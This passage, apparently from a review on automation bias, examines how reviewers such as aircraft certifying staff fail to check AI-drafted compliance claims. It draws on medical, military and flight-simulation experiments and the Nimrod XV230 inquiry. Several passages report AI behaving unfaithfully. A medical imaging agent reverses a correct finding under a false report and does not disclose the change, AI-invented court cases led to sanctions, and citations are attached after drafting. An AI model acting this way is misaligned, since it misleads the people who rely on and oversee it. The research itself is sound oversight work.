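The 7% is a share of all AI-aided assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. However, participants never repeated the task without the AI, and pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation between two attempts.

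Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The number of harmful changes was the same with and without it, at 19 out of 280. But the errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4 without it. This comparison uses only 19 cases in each condition, and the researchers reported no significance test for it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, the public sample included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could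 change their answer.

On the easier images, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Judging from the trial counts, these percentages, like the pathology figure, appear to include trials where the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates roughly doubled, to 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Even those estimates omit some unverified acceptance, because a participant whose first answer was wrong and matched the AI's had nothing to switch, so the trial did not count as following the AI.

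The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing loses little by accepting the AI's answer. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they tested the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people knew much more about AI. The study therefore can't show that military training caused the difference.

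Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. However, this count appears to include people who were right the first time and kept their answer.

An earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found much stronger effects. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale for breast scans. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was a simulation.

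*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the vessel wall. The table shows how each experience group did in the two studies.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
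|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Each percentage for the brain scans comes from only 30 ratings. The mammography comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't measure how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

Part of the gap between these results and the 7% in pathology comes from how the researchers counted, but the situations also differed. The pathologists and cadets gave their own answers before they received the advice. The mammogram readers received the advice before answering, and they had just seen the system get ten cases in a row right. A signer who opens a finished draft from a usually reliable tool is in much the same position as the mammogram readers.

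Nearly all of these figures are for commission errors. Omission errors are harder to test because the software gives the participant nothing to accept or reject. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites older research in which incorrect computer prompts led readers to miss cancers they had detected unaided. Similarly, a status list that leaves out the propeller directive could stop someone from searching for it.

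### Why people skip the check

The most obvious reason people don't check is the effort it takes. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 suspicious references by hand, and they argue that peer reviewers can't realistically verify the 30 to 50 references in a typical paper. Ouyang and Narechania's students hovered over links more often than they clicked them. This is partly because clicking a link requires hovering over it first, but it also suggests that many of them were satisfied with the preview.

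The pathology countdown is better evidence because the researchers controlled it. They estimated how much weight participants gave the AI's estimate in their final answers, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the answer moved fully in step with it). The weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Participants relied more on the AI when they had less time, though they still gave slightly more weight to their own earlier judgement.

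However, effort can't fully explain why people skip checks. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, a check took about a second, yet participants skipped it for nine answers out of ten, probably because they saw no reason to doubt them. For an aircraft's status list, opening the linked directive takes a few seconds, while searching the authority's database for a later revision takes minutes. If people drop the slower check first, they will stop doing the one that exposed the overdue wing inspection.

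Fluent, specific wording may be one reason people don't doubt an answer. A draft that gives a directive number, an interval and a due time to the hour looks as if its writer has read the directive. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Ouyang and Narechania's students gave most chatbots more than 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, even those with less accurate references, and the researchers think plausibility often outweighed verification. This is only an interpretation, because the study had 12 participants and did not compare fluent answers with clumsy ones.

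In real conversations, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of users who asked for support to users who accepted the answer was about 10% higher when the answer expressed uncertainty. The effect is small, and other differences between the answers could explain it. The standard wording of compliance statements doesn't express uncertainty, so the signer gets no such cue even when the tool's output is a guess.

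Specific detail also doesn't reliably show that an AI has looked at the evidence. Roy and colleagues tested AI agents on 20 questions about medical images. In one case, the strongest model correctly described the patient's diaphragm as having a normal dome shape. The researchers then gave it a false finding, supposedly from a radiologist, and it described the same diaphragm as having lost its dome. The model cited the image in its new explanation and didn't mention that it had changed its answer. A reader who saw only the second explanation would have found it detailed and confident.

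Many people seem to treat a citation as proof. Ding and colleagues found that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Some participants unknowingly received random citations taken from other people's questions. They trusted these answers less than answers with relevant citations, but the researchers report that even random citations raised trust compared with none. This advantage disappeared for answers whose random citations participants had checked, which scored 7.55 out of 10, against 7.73 for answers with no citations. The difference was not statistically significant.

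In that experiment, ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the software then searched the web for pages on the same subject, so even the relevant citations were not the sources of the answers. A compliance tool could likewise draft a statement and then attach the directive that best matches it. To the signer, this would look the same as a statement drawn from the directive.

Readers often have no source to open. In Biswas and Lin's data, 31.9% of the answers appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A small audit suggests that the first figure is too high, perhaps by a third, but the gap is still very large. A log entry such as "all ADs complied with" also gives the reader no source to open.

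In the same data, users questioned answers with web addresses more often than answers without them, which is some evidence against the idea that citations discourage checking. The analysis doesn't show why. People may ask harder questions when they want links, or a link may give them something specific to object to. Ding and colleagues randomly assigned the citations, so their result is better evidence of how citations affect trust, but they measured trust on a ten-point scale, which is different from signing a document.

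The evidence is mixed on whether people who like AI check it less. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked. This could mean that doubtful people check more, or that checking lowers trust. In the aircraft task, general attitudes to AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

The West Point cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to see beneficial uses for it, but they were also more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. What someone believes about a particular tool's accuracy may matter more than whether they like AI in general, so an organisation may learn little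 about its reviewers by asking how they feel about AI.

Confidence is not a safer guide. The pathologists were more confident in their estimates with the AI than without it, and those who were more confident when using the AI also relied on it more. Those who were more confident in their unaided judgement relied on the AI slightly less, although that result was of borderline statistical significance.

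### How much expertise helps

In both radiology studies, more experienced readers were less swayed by wrong advice, and the very experienced readers of brain scans were not swayed at all on this measure. Rosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in their pathology experiment, which measured reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). After adjusting for confidence, reliance was about 0.18 lower among people with more than 15 years' experience than among those with less than five. Only two of the 28 participants were in the least experienced group, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

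These results give good reason to doubt that checking rates among students and online participants apply to experts doing their own job. Most pathologists were not misled in most cases, and earlier medical studies cited by Rosbach and colleagues found similar rates of harmful changes, between 6% and 11%. An account of automation bias based only on the mammography study would be too pessimistic.

But expertise isn't reliable protection. The very experienced mammogram readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Roy and colleagues cite Povyakalo and colleagues' study of computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on scans. The least discriminating readers found slightly more cancers with the software (1.6 percentage points). The six most discriminating readers, who had the most to lose by letting the software direct their attention,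 found 14.5 points fewer.

Expertise probably helps most with errors that look wrong to an expert. An experienced mechanic would notice a draft that put a wing fitting on the tail, or a torque value far too high for a small bolt. The 600-hour interval in the wing-fitting example would not look wrong, because it was correct when the mechanic last did the inspection. A mechanic who remembered that inspection might accept the draft more readily than a newcomer who had to look the interval up.

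### How far the results apply to certifying staff

Certifying staff have more reason to check than any of these participants because they answer personally for what they sign. Unlike an online volunteer, who loses nothing by accepting a wrong answer, a signer can lose a licence, and someone may be hurt.

Signers' task is also easier to check in one respect, because a directive states its interval in writing. A signer can open the current revision and compare the numbers. A pathologist estimating the percentage of tumour cells has no document that gives the right answer and must weigh the AI's judgement against their own. The medical results are therefore better evidence of how people are drawn towards a suggestion than of how many wrong directive intervals a signer would miss.

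However, personal responsibility doesn't guarantee that people check. Biswas and Lin mention *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers for submitting court decisions that an AI had invented. The lawyers were licensed and answerable for what they filed, and a search would have shown that the decisions did not exist. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but the lawyers' task was more like checking a directive than reading a scan is.

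The peer reviewers in Xu and colleagues' survey had a similar task to signers but less responsibility. When asked who is mainly responsible for accurate citations, 91.5% of respondents said the authors and 3.2% said the reviewers. A signer who assumes that the records department has already checked the AI's draft may also treat accuracy as mainly someone else's responsibility, contrary to the intent of the rules.

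The 9.77% checking rate for casual questions does not estimate how often certifying staff open a directive, and the 7% rate of harmful changes in pathology is not a false acceptance rate for compliance claims. The reasons for skipping a check are more likely to apply to aircraft maintenance, because licensed staff also run short of time and receive drafts that look right. Experience and liability probably reduce unverified acceptance, but these studies don't show by how much, and experience helps least with errors such as a superseded directive.

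## How do workload, long use and workplace habits weaken checking?

In most experiments on wrong AI advice, each participant judges a few dozen cases in one session, whereas a signer may use the same tool for years. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) considers how long use affects people who review safety evidence for nuclear plants, where one technical review can take months. Adam Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, bases his argument on other people's research. He acknowledges that direct evidence is limited because nuclear regulators have so far made little large-scale use of AI in their reviews.

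Slow review helps because nobody has to decide in seconds, several people see the same submission, and reviewers must write down reasons that others can challenge later. But Stein points out that written reasons protect the review only if the reviewer worked them out. If the reviewer copies the AI's reasoning into the file, the file looks complete even though nobody has examined the evidence.

He names four risks that grow with time. The evidence for them is uneven.

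| Risk | What supports it | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation: people check less as they get used to a reliable tool | Experiments on monitoring automation, mostly over minutes or hours | That the decline continues over months or years of document review |
| Offloading: people leave dense material to the tool | Students who felt that an aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors | That professional reviewers stop reading long submissions |
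| Loss of skill: people forget how to do the work unaided | Research on automation in general, and a before-and-after comparison of doctors | That reviewers lose the ability to check documents |
| Diffused responsibility: each person assumes that someone else checked | An experiment in which pairs did no better than individuals | That this assumption was the reason |

Aircraft maintenance has these risks too, along with time pressure. The records can be as dense as a licensing file, and the aircraft may be due out at six the next morning.

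### Two hundred claims in one shift

In an invented example, a tool drafts 200 compliance claims for a heavy inspection, and each claim takes six minutes to check properly against its source documents. Checking them all would take 20 hours. In one eight-hour shift, a reviewer could check 80 claims properly and leave 120 unchecked, or spend 2 minutes and 24 seconds on each of the 200.

If four of the 200 claims are wrong and the reviewer picks 80 at random, those 80 will include an average of 1.6 wrong claims. The chance that they include all four is about 2%. The reviewer could improve on this by starting with the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, but most of the list would still go unchecked.

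Spreading time evenly across all claims can remove the same check from every one. Suppose four of the six minutes go on searching the authority's database for a later revision, and the other two on reading the linked directive and the log entry. Without the search, 200 claims take 6 hours and 40 minutes. The reviewer finishes within the shift and can truthfully say they opened every link, but they would miss every superseded revision, like the one in the wing-fitting example.

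When people drafted the claims, their drafting speed limited how many needed checking. Someone who needs 15 minutes to write a claim produces 32 in a shift, and a colleague can check those in just over three hours. A tool can draft 200 in less than an hour, and checking those takes two and a half shifts. The organisation can roster enough reviewers, ask the tool for fewer claims, or make each check quicker. If it does none of these and still expects 200 signatures by the end of the day, it has in effect chosen partial checking, whatever its written procedure requires.

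### Why rare errors are harder to find

If four of a draft's 200 claims are wrong, 98% of the reviewer's checks will confirm what the draft said. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did. One likely reason is that people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner.

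The bag-screening percentages don't transfer to compliance claims, because a spanner is visible in the picture of the bag, while a superseded directive looks normal until the reviewer finds its replacement. But like bag screeners, compliance reviewers have to decide when to stop looking, and a long run of correct claims gives them a reason to stop early.

An experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, comes closer to the situation of someone who works with a usually correct tool. In it, 80 undergraduates did a simulated flying task for just over an hour. They kept a symbol on a moving target and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Participants knew that the aid could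 fail and that the gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, although the events were no harder to see with the aid. The aid made unannounced events rare, since aided students had to spot only six events themselves while unaided students had to watch for all 100. It also gave students a reason to stop watching the gauges. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

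Commission errors were even more common. On average, the aided students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. A glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each instruction was wrong.

The aid announced 94% of events, but the students' average estimate was about 81%. The more often students thought it gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors they tended to make, which fits the idea that trust reduces checking. But Skitka asked for these estimates after the task, so students who had checked more may simply have noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

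Stein uses the term "learned carelessness" for what happens when a reliable system trains its users to accept its output with little scrutiny. The time needed to find each error helps explain it. If one claim in 50 is wrong and each check takes six minutes, a reviewer spends five hours per error found. If a better version of the tool gets one claim in 500 wrong, that rises to 50 hours, and nearly every check will turn out to have been unnecessary. Stein suggests that a review aid that is right 95% of the time may therefore cause its most serious failures after users have learned not to check. This prediction is plausible, but an hour-long experiment can't test it.

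A more accurate tool can be safer overall even if people check it less. If a tool gets 5% of 1,000 claims wrong and the reviewer misses a fifth of the errors, the reviewer accepts ten wrong claims. If the tool gets 0.5% wrong and a less careful reviewer misses four-fifths of the errors, four get through. Similarly, in Skitka's experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

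Habituation matters most when the tool's error rate rises without the reviewer knowing. This could happen if a rarer aircraft type comes into the hangar, or if someone stops updating the tool's library of directives. The reviewer would keep the checking habits formed on easy work, even though the claims would be wrong much more often.

### Signing without reading, before AI

People accepted airworthiness claims without checking them long before AI could draft them. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that design flaws dating back to about 1969 had created the danger, and that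 a careful safety case would have identified it and prevented the loss.

According to the executive summary, reprinted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, three organisations worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's project team for the Nimrod carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

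BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these was Hazard H73, the risk of a fire caused by the hot-air duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave its customer the impression that the work was complete, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. Reading the company's reports was the obvious way to find out, but the ministry's team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

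In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' home base, who were the people most likely to know how the aircraft leaked and aged, had played no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

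Much of the Nimrod case resembles what Stein fears from AI. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. The ministry's team could take comfort from having QinetiQ as an independent adviser, but QinetiQ's signature was not an independent check because nobody there had worked from the reports. The organisation was also under strain. According to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, the ministry's logistics organisation had a goal of cutting its output costs by 20% over about five years. Its Nimrod team had delegated management of the safety case to a relatively junior person.

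The Nimrod is one case, investigated because people had died, so it can't show how often people sign safety cases they haven't read. But the problem also arose outside the armed forces. In his speech, Haddon-Cave recalled similar evidence from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground.

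Signatures in aircraft maintenance records can also hide how the work was done. Nick McDonald and colleagues reported in 2000 that about a third of the aircraft technicians they surveyed had not followed the official procedure for the task they had just done. Many said they knew a better or quicker way. These are self-reports, and some technicians may indeed have known a better way. But a later reader or an AI tool would take their signatures to mean that the work followed the manual.

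Organisations can teach staff to rely too much on a machine without meaning to. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare how the US Army ran its Patriot missile system with how the US Navy ran Aegis, its shipborne combat system, and argue that training, procedures and doctrine can build in this over-reliance. In 2003, Patriot crews who trusted the system's classification of targets fired on two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, and killed three people. According to Stein, a later analysis partly blamed training that had put too little weight on checking the classification independently. Missile crews have far less time than certifying staff, so the comparison is useful only for the point about training. Hangar managers who praise fast sign-offs and treat queries about the AI's draft as delays are also teaching staff to over-rely on it.

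### Does a named signature protect?

Aviation rules depend heavily on named people who answer for their decisions. Experiments suggest that accountability can reduce automation bias, but that the effect depends on what people feel accountable for.

In a 2000 paper, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The researchers made some pilots more accountable than others, but this had no significant effect on performance.

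The researchers did find a difference when they later looked at the pilots' own accounts. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the researchers didn't randomly assign how accountable pilots felt, and careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

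The results may differ because airline pilots already work under strong accountability, so an experimenter can add little to it. Certifying staff also already sign with a name and licence number, so another signature box on the form probably won't change much. Stein similarly distinguishes internalised accountability, which he considers protective, from mere compliance with a procedure.

Software may also weaken its users' sense of responsibility, as Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. Results from the students in Skitka's study give this some support. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation) and more commission errors (0.66). The analysis included only 39 students, who answered the questions after the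 task.

The Nimrod sign-offs are stronger evidence against relying on a signature alone. The people who approved the safety case had professional duties and identifiable roles, but they did not read the reports in 2004. The review later held several of them responsible. A signature makes it easier to find out later who approved a claim, but it will do more to prevent errors if signers expect to explain how they checked. Stein recommends that sign-offs make clear who exercised independent judgement and on what basis. For the wing fitting, the signer could record the date of the database search and the revision it found. Nobody has tested whether this reduces errors in compliance work, and people can also fill in these details by habit.

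Adding a second person did not help in another of Skitka's experiments, which used the same flying task. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs, which made about as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. The "co-pilot" had to help monitor the instruments while doing a sheet of 75 multiplication problems. A second signer in a hangar would often be busy with other work too.

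Stein interprets this kind of result as diffused responsibility, but the experiment measured only errors, so it can't show why they happened. The co-pilots may have assumed that their partner was watching, or may have been looking at the arithmetic. With 48 pairs, the study could also have missed a small benefit from a second person. Still, it gives little reason to expect that two people who look at the same AI draft will catch many more errors than one.

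The same experiment tested reminders and training. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid, but it made no difference. Telling students during training that they must verify the instructions, rather than that they could, also made no difference. Students who also learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 among those told only that they must verify. This extra training did not significantly reduce omission errors.

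An on-screen note telling the signer to check AI output before signing is much like the "Verify" prompt. It costs almost nothing and lets the organisation show after an accident that it told signers to check, but this experiment suggests that it may not change what people do.

### Regular review without AI

People may lose the ability to do a task if they stop doing it. The clearest recent evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After it came into regular use, the figure for colonoscopies done without it fell to 22.4%. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so the AI may not have caused the whole drop.

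Spotting a growth on a moving image is a perceptual skill and may fade faster than the ability to read a directive. In compliance work, the skill most at risk is probably finding what the draft leaves out. A reviewer who always starts from the tool's list never has to work out which directives apply, and after a few years a newer colleague may never have done so.

Stein proposes doing selected reviews without AI on a regular schedule, so that staff keep the skills they need to judge its output. He compares this with aviation training in which the instructor deliberately makes the automation fail. The organisation also has to keep the original data, older analysis tools and manual procedures available, because staff can't practise with records they can reach only through the AI tool.

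He cites no trial of such exercises in document review. His closest evidence is from aviation, where training with deliberate failures reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. Skitka's training result also suggests that people can learn to expect errors. But this evidence is about knowing that a tool may fail, while the case for practice without AI depends mainly on people being able to do the tool's work themselves.

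Practising checks by hand each month is a reasonable precaution because it takes little time. At six minutes a claim, a reviewer could check 20 claims in two hours. Practising finding omissions would take longer, because the reviewer would also need to list the applicable directives before seeing the tool's list.

Staff will probably take more care than usual when they know they are doing an exercise, so good results would show that they can still check a claim unaided, but not that they do so on an ordinary night shift. No study in this field shows how often people need to practise, so two hours a month is a guess. Someone who rushes the exercise with 200 drafted claims waiting may learn little from it.

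## Which ways of showing the evidence help reviewers catch errors?

When a reviewer has too many claims to check in the time available, software can shorten each check by displaying the evidence on screen. It might show the whole document, only the paragraphs relevant to the claim, or an AI's explanation of why the claim is right. The shorter forms save time, but some lead people to accept more wrong answers.

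### Documents, passages and AI explanations compared

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, tested all three. They recruited 162 adults in the United States through an online platform and asked them to check information that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, participants marked the AI's five answers as correct or incorrect: the study's location, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

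The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones as well. About 30% of the answers that participants saw were wrong. For an article about a grouse in Scotland, one wrong answer placed the study in Alberta, Canada.

The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to each kind of evidence. The first group could read and search the full article, which the other groups could not open. The second group had passage retrieval, which shows the original paragraphs most relevant to a claim, without a machine-written verdict. The software scored each paragraph by the words it shared with the answer and the name of its field, then showed the top three. The third group read a language model's explanation of the answer.

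| | Full document | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Explanations cut the time by almost half, and accuracy was about five points lower with them. The differences in accuracy and confidence were not statistically significant. Judged on time and accuracy alone, the explanations seem worthwhile. The acceptance rate is more worrying, because people with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers when only 70% were right.

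### Why overall accuracy hides missed errors

Overall accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. A participant who accepted every answer would have scored 70% and caught no errors. For airworthiness claims, the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong claims that reviewers accept, matters more than overall accuracy.

Irons and colleagues plot each group's accuracy on the wrong answers but print no values for it. The rates below are therefore a derivation from their other figures. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers that a group accepted, and *c* the share of right answers that it accepted. With 30% of the answers wrong:

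- acceptance = 0.7*c* + 0.3*f*
- accuracy = 0.7*c* + 0.3(1 − *f*)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *c* and leaves acceptance − accuracy = 0.6*f* − 0.3. Rearranged, this gives:

- *f* = 0.5 + (acceptance − accuracy) ÷ 0.6

For the explanation group, that is 0.5 + (0.865 − 0.808) ÷ 0.6, or about 60%. Putting *f* into either line gives *c*, which we can use to calculate the share of right answers that the group rejected.

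| Derived rate | Full document | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

These rates are approximate because the 30% share of wrong answers was an average and the researchers excluded some responses. If the true share was between 27% and 33%, the false acceptance rates would be 24% to 28% for full documents, 16% to 22% for passages and 59% to 61% for explanations.

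The published tests on the wrong answers are consistent with this ranking. The explanation group did significantly worse than the full-document group, by 1.18 standard deviations (a derived gap of 33 percentage points), and worse than the passage group, by 1.78 (40 points). The paper's text reports no such test between passages and full documents, so the derived figures of 19% for passages and 26% for full documents don't establish that passages catch more errors. The safer conclusion is that people with passages caught about as many errors in less time.

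The passage group also rejected more right answers, which creates work. Suppose three reviewers each check 200 compliance claims, four of them wrong, and make mistakes at the derived rates:

| Kind of evidence | Wrong claims accepted | Right claims rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 1.1 | 18 | 91% |
| Three passages | 0.8 | 31 | 84% |
| AI explanation | 2.4 | 4 | 97% |

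Because the list has so few errors, the explanations would give the highest overall accuracy while letting through more than half of the wrong claims. An organisation that chose its review software by accuracy would therefore pick the worst of the three for catching errors. The passages would add work, since a second look at the 31 rejected claims would take about three hours at six minutes each. The calculation also assumes that people miss the same share of errors when errors are rare, but they probably miss more.

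The 60% applies to one kind of explanation. The researchers' prompt told the model to justify the answer, although for some wrong answers the model explained why they were wrong instead. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it thought the answer was correct, but the same small model, gpt-oss-20B, produced both the answers and the explanations. A stronger model told to look for faults would probably expose more errors. Irons and colleagues also mention explanations that argue both for and against a claim, which earlier research suggests may reduce over-reliance without eliminating it.

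Participants who read explanations put more trust in the AI that had written the answers, and people who trusted that AI more accepted more of its answers. Participants rated the explanations no more trustworthy than the passages or the articles, so asking reviewers whether they trust the explanations would not have revealed the problem.

Participants were members of the public with little at stake, and Irons and colleagues think professionals might be less inclined to accept an AI's explanation. But the researchers excluded articles on which participants had not opened the evidence. People rarely open sources in ordinary use, so the false acceptance rate could be well above 26% when the evidence is a full document behind a link.

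### Claims that combine several records

For each article, two of the five answers were short facts (the location and the technology), and the other three were lists or summaries. For the short facts, accuracy was similar whichever evidence people had. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with AI explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating.

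The groups also accepted lists and summaries at very different rates, with people who had explanations accepting the most and people who had passages the fewest. Irons and colleagues suggest that people accepted answers because it was easier when checking was hard and an explanation was available, and rejected answers when their three passages weren't enough to judge them.

The grouse article shows why summaries are harder to check. According to the correct summary, feeding the predators cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. To confirm this, a reader must find all the figures. If one is in a fourth paragraph that the passages don't include, the reader can't confirm the summary from them, even though it is right.

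Most compliance claims depend on several documents, so they are closer to these summaries than to the short facts. Three paragraphs from the directive would support only part of such a claim. A tool could instead retrieve a separate passage for each fact and flag any fact for which it finds none. The reviewer would then know whether to open the full record or reject the claim.

The search method can also affect whether reviewers catch errors. In the CSIRO experiment, the software used the AI's answer as the search query. If a draft contains an outdated instruction, such as "inspect every 600 hours", a search for matching words will tend to return the superseded revision, which matches the draft. This problem didn't arise in the experiment because the passages always came from the right article. A compliance tool would need to search for the revision now in force, regardless of the draft's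 wording.

### Links and supporting reasons

Many products show a link to a source together with the AI's reasons for its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They had 308 US adults each answer eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional AI. Participants were not told that half of the AI's answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, and others came with a paragraph of supporting reasons, three clickable links, or both.

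| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Reasons and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. The high percentages in the last column are therefore a poor guide to how reviewers who know their subject would do, and the differences between the rows are more useful.

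Reasons made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Adding reasons to the links raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of the reduction from links alone.

Accuracy averaged over right and wrong answers would have been misleading here too. It rose from 44.5% when participants saw nothing extra to 47.7% when they saw reasons, even though they caught fewer of the wrong answers.

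Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked were still usually wrong, although the linked pages were relevant and generally accurate. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect how careful they were. Readers given a link must also find the right sentence on a long page, whereas passage retrieval finds it for them. Neither experiment compared links with passages directly.

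Supporting reasons did help participants catch errors when the reasons contradicted the answer. Theta's answer to one question was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its reasons gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the twelve sets of reasons for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose reasons were consistent.

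A compliance tool that shows its working could expose similar slips. If it displayed "last inspected at 4,120 hours, interval 500 hours, next due at 4,720", a signer could catch the mistake by adding the first two numbers. Showing the working would not expose the error in the wing-fitting example, where the arithmetic was correct.

### Confidence labels

A tool can show a confidence label instead of giving reasons. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied these labels in *When Should I Trust This?*, using eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States.

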